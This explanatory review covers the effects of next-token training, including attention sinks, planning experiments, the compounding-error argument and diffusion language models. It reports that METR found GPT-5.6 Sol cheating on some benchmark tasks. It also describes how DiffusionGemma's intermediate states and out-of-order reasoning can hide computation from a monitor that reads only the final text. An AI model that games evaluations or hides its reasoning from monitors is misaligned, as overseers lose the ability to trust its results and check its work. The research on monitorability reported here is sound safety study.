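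The sink is usually the first token because the causal mask makes it the only one that every position can use. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested both parts of this explanation on GPT-2-style models. The first token received 46 percent of all attention with ordinary softmax, but 4 percent with a version that lets the weights sum to less than one. When the researchers kept ordinary softmax but removed the causal mask among the first ten tokens, the sink moved to the fifth token.

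The sink can form without a special start marker, but a model trained with one can come to rely on it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports results for a model trained with a marker at the start of every text. When the marker was removed at test time, the sink vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. A model trained without a fixed marker formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first.

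Sinks are therefore mostly a useful mechanism that models learn during training, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that forcibly removing them can make a model worse. Some newer designs give each head a learned gate, which lets the head output nothing without needing a sink. But softmax may not be the only cause of sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a recurrent model without softmax attention.

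### Training from right to left

A model can also learn to predict each token from the ones after it. The chain rule works in this direction too:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ) · p(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ) · … · p(x₁ | x₂, …, xₙ)

The product of a text's next-token probabilities and the product of its previous-token probabilities both equal the probability of the text, so a perfect model would have the same perplexity in either direction. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this to any fixed order of prediction. Any measured difference must therefore come from how well real models learn.

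*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) trained identical models to predict the same texts forwards or backwards, and found a small but consistent advantage for forward prediction. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found the same advantage in GPT-2 models of three sizes trained on neuroscience papers. The backward models always had higher perplexity, but did about as well as the forward models on BrainBench, a neuroscience test.

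Text can be harder to predict in one direction than in the other. For example, if a text gives two large primes and then their product, a forward model can multiply the primes to predict the product, but a backward model has to factor the product to predict the primes. The total uncertainty is the same in both directions, but factoring takes far more computation. Ordinary writing may have a milder version of this asymmetry if later sentences tend to follow from earlier ones by easy steps.

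The forward and backward models have the same mask and loss relative to their direction, so the advantage of forward prediction seems to come from the data and the difficulty of learning it. Training from right to left would not cure the reversal curse. If the name came before the title in training, the model would be good at recalling the name from the title but bad at recalling the title from the name.

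### When the correct answer is improbable text

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that understanding language models requires looking at the problem they were trained to solve. If that problem is predicting text, models should do better when the correct output is common text, even in tasks where its frequency is irrelevant.

GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct answer was a more likely piece of text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17 percent if it was 29, a number people write much less often. GPT-4 also decoded 51 percent of messages in a simple cipher when they were likely sentences, but only 13 percent when they were unlikely sequences of words.

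Bayes' rule gives a simple account:

p(answer | input) ∝ p(input | answer) · p(answer)

Suppose a rough count favours 29 over 30 by three to one, but 30 is ten times as common in text. The model should answer 30, with a probability of 77 percent. If a careful count favours 29 by a thousand to one, the model should answer 29, with a probability of 99 percent. The preference for common answers therefore matters most when a model's calculation is uncertain. It also means the score of 97 percent probably overstates how well GPT-4 could count to 30, since some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

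In this account, the effect comes from the data and from a loss that rewards matching the data's frequencies, not from the causal mask. An encoder-decoder trained to predict the same text would also learn that 30 is more common than 29.

Reasoning should reduce the effect, because a model that writes out its count has less need to guess. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers should also help, since it rewards the correct number however rare it is. In 2024 the original research team tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It did much better than its predecessors but was still more accurate when the answer was probable text, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. Both GPT-4 and o1 are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect in late-2026 models.

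## Tests of planning ahead and of error accumulation

Two common criticisms of next-token prediction are that a model that writes one token at a time cannot plan, and that its small errors add up until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. The best evidence for the planning criticism points to a weakness in training, although critics often blame both problems on autoregressive generation.

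### A path-finding task that defeats next-token training

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle that is easy to solve backwards but hard to solve forwards. Several paths lead out from a central point and never meet again. The prompt lists every link in random order, then names the central point as the start and the end of one path as the goal. The model has to write the path from start to goal.

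Suppose one path runs 5, 12, 40, 66 and the other runs 5, 31, 7, 82, and the goal is 82. The only link to 82 comes from 7, and the only link to 7 comes from 31. Tracing the links back from 82 gives the answer, but the model has to write 31 before 7, so it needs to do the tracing before choosing between 12 and 31.

Teacher forcing lets a model avoid most of this work during training, because the model always gets the correct earlier part of the answer.

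| Number to predict | Answer so far | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 5 | Trace the path back from 82 |
| 7 | 5, 31 | Look up the link that starts at 31 |
| 82 | 5, 31, 7 | Look up the link that starts at 7 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the look-up, it makes errors only on the first choice. Training helps little with that choice, because finding 31 takes a chain of look-ups, and a model that gets most of the chain right does no better than one that gets none right. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model would have to find one combination among 100,000.

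The researchers trained a small GPT-style model, GPT-2 Large and the recurrent model Mamba on up to 200,000 puzzles, until they made no mistakes on the training set. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is 50 percent of the time with two paths and 20 percent with five. When the researchers put a randomly chosen first step into the answer, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, so they had learned the shortcut.

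When the models had to write the path from the goal back to the start, even those trained from scratch learned the task. They still predicted one token at a time with the same loss, so neither autoregressive writing nor next-token prediction makes the task impossible. The difficulty comes from next-token training on answers whose first token depends on later ones. Attention is not the cause, since Mamba, which has no attention, also failed on the forward version.

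A useful chain of thought for this task would also write the path backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their training examples leave out the reasoning that the first choice requires, so their result is about models that have to answer immediately. A model that could write the reversed path before its answer would face only easy predictions.

Other researchers have since looked for a way to train models on the task without that help. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models trained with a variant of masked-token prediction solve it reliably. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that a decoder-only model can represent a solution, but that whether teacher forcing could find it was still an open question.

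Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects writing. A novelist may start by inventing a backstory that will resolve the plot, but reveal it only after the conflict it explains. A model trained on the finished novel can learn to predict the resolution from the backstory without learning to plan either. They did not test this, and novels contain far more clues to their structure than a shuffled list of links does.

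### Open-ended tasks and multi-token prediction

The path-finding puzzle has one right answer. In a follow-up paper, *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested tasks with many right answers. They compare these tasks to inventing a joke such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question.

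In the simplest task, a model learns a set of groups, each with a parent and several children. It must write two children followed by their shared parent, in a combination not seen in training. The efficient method is to pick a parent first, then two of its children. But during training, the model sees both children before it has to predict the parent, so it can identify the parent without having chosen it first. It then has to learn separately which children can appear together. With 100 parents and 10 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but 9,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

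The researchers scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, new and different from one another. They compared ordinary next-token training with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once. Their version, teacherless training, replaces the answer with placeholder tokens, so the model has to predict all of it from the prompt. They combined this with the ordinary next-token loss.

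Multi-token prediction raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model nearly fivefold on the family task and on a harder task that involved finding triangles in a network. It also raised scores on two tasks about constructing new patterns. Most of the difference arose because the models trained only on next tokens repeated their training examples more often.

This failure is milder than the one in the path-finding task. Next-token training did work, but it needed more data, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. They did not test chain of thought or reinforcement learning.

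Multi-token prediction has been less effective in other tests. In the path-finding study, teacherless training solved some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the models could not fit even the training data. The sequel found little or no gain for a Transformer with 86 million parameters, and it cites another multi-token method that makes models of about 300 million parameters worse. When the team fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied at the same quality on one dataset, but not consistently on another.

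Developers of large models have used a more limited form of this training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, to predict one extra token at each position. These extra predictions can also serve as drafts for speculative decoding. Predicting one extra token is much less demanding than predicting a whole answer, so the fivefold gain is a poor guide to how much V3's training helps.

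### Whether earlier positions prepare for later tokens

A model might learn some planning from ordinary text, because training adjusts the vectors at each position partly to reduce the loss on later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways an earlier vector could help with a later prediction. In "pre-caching", the model computes something it doesn't need yet but can use later. With "breadcrumbs", the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

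To separate them, the researchers trained "myopic" models. These could still use earlier vectors, but training no longer adjusted those vectors to help with later predictions. If pre-caching matters, myopic models should do worse.

The models did pre-cache on an artificial task designed to require it. They had to add up a function of ten earlier numbers, which was much easier if they had already computed the function at each position. In one version, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic model had a loss of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

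On ordinary text, the difference was small for models with GPT-2's smallest architecture:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 26.6 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30.0 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopic model kept 94 percent of the improvement that comes from using earlier positions, so breadcrumbs account for most of that improvement. But in a second set of models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. All the training texts were only 64 tokens long, so there was little later text to plan for.

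*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2. The features that helped most in predicting up to five tokens ahead tended to be ones the model already used to predict the next token. Planning also seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained on path-finding held much more about distant ones. This difference appeared with both next-token and multi-token training.

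### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming verse is a good test of planning over a longer distance, because a poet who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find no word that both rhymes and makes sense. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

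The researchers built a partial copy of the model out of 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word. They used the copy to trace which features contributed to the model writing "rabbit". Some of the most important features were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

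To check that these features had a real effect, the team changed them in the original model:

- When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model changed its wording in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit".
- When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model became likely to end the line with "green". Making the same change at any other token had no effect.
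- They added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 percent of cases.

One of these poems began with a silver moon casting its gentle light, and the model originally ended the next line with "night". With the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the feature had overridden the rhyme too. The rest of the line also changed to suit the new ending.

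This is strong evidence that a model writing one token at a time can choose a word in advance and write towards it. The model stores the plan at the line break, much as a model could store a secret word in hangman.

The experiment does not show how often models plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model failed to plan in the other poems or their tools failed to detect the planning. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from these successes. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, the result cannot show that pretraining alone taught it to plan.

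The difference from the path-finding task may come from how easily a model can learn each kind of plan. Planning a rhyme takes one association, from a sound to a word. Even a vague idea of the ending helps predict the words before it, so training can improve the plan gradually. In the path-finding task, a partly correct plan doesn't help.

### The compounding-error argument

The second criticism assumes that the model is good at predicting each token and asks what happens over many of them. The neural-network researcher Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, gave its best-known form. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

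P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from an error. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

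The formula also applies to any process that takes many steps without correcting mistakes. It applies equally to encoder-decoder and decoder-only models, and to a person who types an essay without rereading it. In the interview, LeCun proposed a system that would plan its answer before writing it. It would first improve an abstract representation of the answer, then pass that to an autoregressive decoder to put into words.

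*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors are not spread evenly. It cites research that found that only about 9 percent of the tokens in natural text were "key tokens", and that the loss on those tokens tracked performance on practical tasks while the loss on the rest did not. But concentrating errors does not by itself make a correct answer more likely. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains 90 key tokens, the average error rate is still 1 in 1,000, and all the errors fall on the key tokens. Each key token then has an error rate of 1.1 percent, and the probability of getting all 90 right is again 37 percent. The objection works only if most of the supposed errors on other tokens never made the answer wrong, so that the real value of *e* is lower.

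### What recovery changes

A stronger reply is that models can recover from their mistakes. An autoregressive model can write that its last step was wrong and redo it, although, unlike a diffusion model, it can't delete a token. An agent can run a program, see an error message and fix the code.

Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e = 0.001 at each step, and that a model in error recovers with probability r = 0.1. In the long run, mistakes begin as often as they end, so

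share of steps in error = e / (e + r) = 0.001 / 0.101 ≈ 1%

With recovery, the model has a 99 percent chance of being on the right track after 1,000 tokens, compared with 37 percent without it. On average, the model has made about one mistake by then, which lasted about ten tokens.

The probability that the model has made no mistake is still 37 percent. Which figure matters depends on the task. A mistaken step in a proof does no harm if the model corrects it before giving the final version, but an agent that deletes the wrong file may be unable to recover it.

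Checking finished answers is another way to recover from errors. If each attempt has a 37 percent chance of success and software can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts give a 99 percent chance that at least one is correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar point when they distinguish the two criticisms. A program that checks each step and backtracks can correct the occasional mistakes of a model that predicts well, but it cannot extract a plan from a model that never learned one.

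Miranda proposes using a strict checker, such as the proof language Lean, to test whether the formula with recovery fits real systems better than LeCun's, but reports no results.

### How earlier mistakes affect later ones

Models do not always recover from a mistake. Muru Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models such as GPT-4, after starting with a wrong answer, often justified it with false claims. The models could frequently identify those claims as false when given them separately. In those cases they had the information to avoid the second error, but the wrong answer in the context made a supporting explanation the likely continuation.

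Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the effect over long tasks. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when answering directly, even the best Qwen3 or Gemma 3 model tested, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

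The error rate also rose as the task went on. The longer context or the model's own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

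Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, so the length of the history mattered. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy over a long, correct history, but they still became less accurate when the history contained mistakes.

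One explanation is that next-token training teaches a model to continue a text in the same way it has been going, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to contain another. The same ability lets a model learn from correct examples in its prompt. Teacher forcing adds to the problem because the model never trains on text containing its own mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is known as exposure bias.

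Self-conditioning conflicts with LeCun's assumption that errors are independent, but it cannot reduce the chance of a perfect run, because it starts only after the first mistake. It does weaken the argument from recovery. If mistakes in the context reduced the chance of recovery in the earlier example from 10 percent to 1 percent per step, the long-run share of steps in error would rise from 1 percent to 9 percent.

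### What reasoning models change

Reasoning removed the effect in the same test. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right.

The researchers suggest two reasons why the reasoning models showed less self-conditioning. First, reinforcement learning rewards success, so it may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the same style. Second, the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models worked on each new turn without referring back to their previous answers. The second explanation has some support, because removing the earlier conversation also reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason. Asking those models to check their own answers helped less.

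Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open-weight models at the time, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. The table shows how many numbers the reasoning models could add while getting at least 80 percent of the totals right. The last column is the error rate per step that would produce this result if LeCun's assumptions held.

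| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A step usually takes more than one token, so the implied error rate per token would be even lower. These are 2025 models. The task is easier than one where each step depends on the last, because the numbers can in principle be added in any order.

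Sinha and colleagues also use LeCun's formula to reach a more optimistic conclusion. Solving it for the length at which a model has a 50 percent chance of success gives

length = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, a model that is 99 percent accurate per step has about a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. That improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it would let the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability.

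### How long a task agents can finish

Adding numbers is much simpler than the work people give to agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks performance on more realistic tasks, mostly in software. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it found that this length was doubling about every seven months. If errors were independent and permanent, developers would have to halve the error rate for each doubling.

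METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the margins of error of the old ones. But models soon approached the limit of what the new set could measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the set's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

Cheating by models has made time horizons harder to interpret. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated on some tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It did not consider any of these figures robust.

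Even 11 hours is hard to reconcile with independent, permanent errors. If a task of that length took an agent 100,000 tokens, a 50 percent success rate without any recovery would require fewer than one fatal error per 140,000 tokens. It is more likely that agents make many more mistakes than that and correct most of them, using test results and error messages that LeCun's formula leaves out.

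## Comparison with diffusion language models

An autoregressive model can correct a wrong token only by writing more text. A diffusion language model can replace the token itself, at least for a while, because it refines all the positions in a block of text together. Both kinds of model can learn from the same text with almost the same network, so comparing them helps show which traits come from writing left to right.

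Diffusion comes from image generation, where a model learns to remove random noise from a picture. The first attempts to apply it to text date from 2021, according to Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026).

### How a model learns to refine a block

The training program takes a piece of real text, picks a noise level between 0 and 1, and corrupts each token with that probability. Masked diffusion replaces the token with a blank, while uniform diffusion replaces it with a random token from the vocabulary.

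| Noise level | Masked diffusion | Uniform diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | I really like chocolate | I really like chocolate |
| 0.5 | I (blank) like (blank) | I seven like under |
| 1 | (blank) (blank) (blank) (blank) | green seven of under |

A masked diffusion model reads corrupted text in both directions and learns to give the original tokens a high probability. This is close to BERT's training. The main difference is that the share of hidden tokens varies (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*). BERT was always given most of the text, while a diffusion model also trains on text with almost every token hidden, so it can learn to write from nothing.

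The model generates text by starting with a block of noise and predicting every position. The software keeps the least uncertain predictions, puts fresh noise in the other positions and runs the model again. In the simplest form of masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in. Tokens don't become fixed this way in uniform diffusion, because any token in the block could be noise and the model has to evaluate all of them at every step.

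Most large diffusion language models generate text one block at a time. The software freezes each finished block, stores its keys and values in a cache, and starts the next block from noise. Such a model is still autoregressive from block to block, and it can revise only the block it is working on.

### Why tokens sampled together can clash

Suppose a two-word block should read "she sells" or "they sell", with equal probability. The model correctly gives "she" and "they" 50 percent each in the first position, and "sells" and "sell" 50 percent each in the second. If the software draws both words in the same step, neither draw can depend on the other, so

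p(she, sell) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

A diffusion language model can fill in several words in one pass, but it draws each of them independently. Suppose a sentence could begin with "she was" or "they were", with equal probability. Even if the model predicts the correct probabilities for each position, half of its samples will be ungrammatical, such as "she were". Drawing one word per step avoids these mismatches, because the model predicts the verb with "she" already in place, but diffusion then needs at least as many passes as autoregressive generation.

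The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise used in DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind. The software measures the entropy of each prediction, which is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. It accepts tokens from lowest entropy to highest, and stops once their total entropy exceeds 0.1. In the example, it accepts one word and replaces the other with noise. If the model were choosing between two candidates at each position, the software could accept 13 tokens at once when the likelier candidate had a probability of 99.9 percent, but only two at 99 percent.

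This reduces clashes but does not eliminate them. *SetCommit* (2026) points out that ranking each position separately by confidence can select several neighbouring tokens that depend on each other.

### DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

DeepMind released DiffusionGemma in June 2026 and published its report in July. DeepMind made the model by retraining Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts that uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. The first stage of retraining taught the model to repair corrupted blocks of 256 tokens. The second used reinforcement learning to improve its answers and reduce the number of steps it needs. Together, the two stages used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's training.

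DiffusionGemma can still write left to right with the same weights, which allows a three-way comparison. These are DeepMind's results with reasoning switched on:

| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
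| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service agent) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |

On AIME, retraining lowered the score by 4.1 points even when the model wrote left to right, and switching to diffusion lowered it by another 15.1. The loss was smaller on most other tests. Across the seven tests that DeepMind ran on every model in its comparison, Gemma 4 averaged 89.3, while DiffusionGemma averaged 86.3 writing left to right and 80.8 using diffusion.

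With reasoning switched off, the same averages are 83.9, 75.9 and 72.6. Most of the loss then comes from retraining, and less than a third comes from the switch to diffusion. Answer length may be part of the reason, since Gemma 4 wrote 1,816 tokens per answer in this setting and DiffusionGemma wrote about 1,000 or fewer in both modes. The drop from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma therefore doesn't isolate the effect of writing order.

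### Speed for one user and for many

On one H100 processor, a DiffusionGemma step takes 13.56 milliseconds and produces 19.74 tokens on average, which gives

19.74 ÷ 0.01356 ≈ 1,456 tokens per second

DeepMind's average over the seven tests is slightly higher, at 1,479. Gemma 4 writes 303 tokens per second with speculative decoding and 204 without it.

A DiffusionGemma step processes 256 positions but takes only 3.2 times as long as a single-token step in Gemma 4. However, DiffusionGemma processes about 13 positions for every token it produces, so its advantage shrinks as batching uses up the processor's spare capacity. Gemma 4 overtakes DiffusionGemma in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests. DeepMind had not yet optimized DiffusionGemma for large batches, so the crossover could move.

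The number of steps also varies with the task. The limit is 48, but the software stops early when the average entropy is very low and two steps in a row give the same text. DiffusionGemma averaged 9 steps per block on GSM8K and 15 on GPQA Diamond, and needed two or three to extract data into a fixed format.

### A sum with the answer first

DeepMind asked both models to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², giving the answer first and then the reasoning. With its separate reasoning mode switched off, Gemma 4 began with "−1". It then worked through the calculation correctly, reached −25 and added a correction.

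DiffusionGemma's first guess was also −1. It changed this to −15 in the next step, then settled on −25 as it filled in the working further along in the block. The finished reply took five steps, and it starts with the right answer and contains none of the earlier guesses.

As in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding puzzle, the first token in this task depends on work that comes later in the text. DeepMind chose this single example to illustrate the point, and an autoregressive model can avoid the problem by reasoning before it answers.

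A diffusion model can revise an early answer, but it doesn't always do so. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes asking the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, again with the answer first. The model changed its answer from 9 to 8 after working out the square roots. In other cases it stopped revising an early answer and the text around it before finishing the reasoning, often when the correction would have shifted every later token by one place.

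Sudoku also suits a model that can fill in positions in any order, but DiffusionGemma solved none of the test puzzles before fine-tuning. After light fine-tuning on Sudoku, it solved 84.4 percent. DeepMind gives no score for Gemma 4 with the same fine-tuning for comparison.

### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

The biggest confound is that DiffusionGemma began as an autoregressive model. It learned nearly all its knowledge and skills through next-token prediction, and then had a comparatively short time to learn diffusion. Several other differences also affect the scores:

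- DeepMind's reinforcement learning aimed for very few steps, at some cost in quality. With so few steps, the model occasionally gets stuck repeating a word.
- The architecture, training settings and mixture of data all came from Gemma 4, and may not be the best choices for diffusion.
- DiffusionGemma reasons more briefly. On the seven tests it averaged 4,001 tokens by diffusion and 5,184 left to right, against 7,207 for Gemma 4.
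- With images in the prompt, the model sometimes fails to mark the end of its reasoning. DeepMind blames this for a score of 54.3 on MMMU-Pro with reasoning, compared with 66.0 without.

These problems probably make diffusion look worse than it would in a model designed for it. The inherited training makes diffusion look better, because it gave DiffusionGemma abilities that a diffusion model trained from scratch would have needed far more computation to learn.

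DiffusionGemma also keeps much of the autoregressive design. It processes the prompt and all finished blocks under a causal mask, and it writes blocks of 256 tokens in order, so a reply of 4,000 tokens takes 16 blocks. The comparison therefore tests the order of writing only within each block, and does not test what a model gains from reading a prompt in both directions.

Even within a block, the model tends to work from left to right. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded when the software first accepted each token in 600 replies, and correlated this order with the order of the text. A correlation of 1 means strict left-to-right writing, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual answers and open-ended replies, but −0.04 for JSON, a structured data format.

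For mathematics, the correlation rose to 0.91 when measured over stretches of 64 tokens instead of single tokens. The text therefore settles roughly from start to finish, with much disorder over short distances. The study tested only this one diffusion model, so it cannot show whether this tendency comes from Gemma 4's training or from the way people write.

### Whether people can read the intermediate states

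DiffusionGemma passes the current tokens and an extra vector for each position from one step to the next. To make that vector, the model averages the vectors of all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and runs the result through a small network. If the model assigns 60 percent to "chocolate" and 40 percent to "tea" at a position, the average is 0.6 times the vector for "chocolate" plus 0.4 times the vector for "tea". The next step therefore receives information about both candidates even if the software discards the visible token.

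This matters for opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something readable. Engels and colleagues, also at DeepMind, calculated upper bounds with the program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had published:

| Model | Depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
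| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The middle row assumes all 48 steps. The model usually takes 12 to 16, which would make the figure about a third as large.

To test whether the intermediate states are readable, the researchers first limited what information the vectors could carry. At each position, they kept the probabilities of only the most likely tokens and gave all the others equal probability. Keeping only the top eight tokens, or only those with a probability above 3 percent, didn't reduce scores in programming, mathematics and science.

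They then examined the surviving tokens on 800 real user prompts. With the 3 percent threshold, more than 85 percent of the tokens were recognisable guesses, even in the first steps. These tokens matched the final token at that position or at one up to ten places away, or were close in meaning to one of these. The top-eight rule kept many tokens that fit none of these descriptions, mostly improbable ones at positions where another token already had nearly all the probability.

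Engels and colleagues conclude that the intermediate states are largely readable, though they acknowledge that the argument "is not airtight". A token that looks like a guess could carry another meaning, as could a word in a chain of thought. Redwood's measure of serial depth doesn't count intermediate states that blend tokens as readable, so the choice between 1.1 and 28.6 depends partly on how "readable" is defined.

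The researchers also tested monitorability, meaning whether a second model can infer facts about a model's reasoning from what it writes. In one type of test, they made a change to the prompt that altered the answer, and the monitor had to detect the change's influence. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well. DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter, which usually makes monitoring harder, so length doesn't explain its good result. But the replies ran over many blocks, and reasoning can pass from one block to the next only as finished text, so reasoning inside a single block could be less transparent than these tests suggest.

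### Reasoning out of written order

Even when people can read each intermediate state, they may struggle to follow how one led to the next. Engels and colleagues found several examples of DiffusionGemma reasoning in a different order from the finished text. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be empty, although most of the wording was still unsettled. The final answer was 50 tokens long. When writing a program, it settled the main loop before the variables and comments that appear above the loop.

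Their most important example involves a sequence of numbers in which each term depends on earlier ones. The prompt's instruction was to write "Gold" instead of 3 whenever the units digit was 3. In some runs DiffusionGemma wrote the 3, used it to compute the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The calculation depended on a digit that does not appear in the finished text, so a monitor that reads only the reply would miss it.

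The model can also represent two versions of a text at once. At one point in the question about square numbers, it gave roughly equal probability to a sentence with a one-digit answer and the same sentence with a two-digit answer. The extra digit moved all the later words one position along. The researchers found no convincing case of two versions with substantially different meanings.

A monitor could read the most likely tokens at every step, which would reveal the missing 3. This record might even show more about how an answer took shape than an autoregressive model's text does. But the monitor's input would be much longer and take more compute to process, and the researchers didn't test such a monitor.

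### Models trained from scratch

A model trained by diffusion from the start avoids DiffusionGemma's main confound. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, was an early large example. Its successor, iLLaDA, is the same size but was trained on five times as much text. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares both with Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from Alibaba.

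| | LLaDA | iLLaDA | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 12 trillion | 18 trillion |
| Average score, base model | 51.1 | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| Average score, after post-training | 54.5 | 67.1 | 77.1 |
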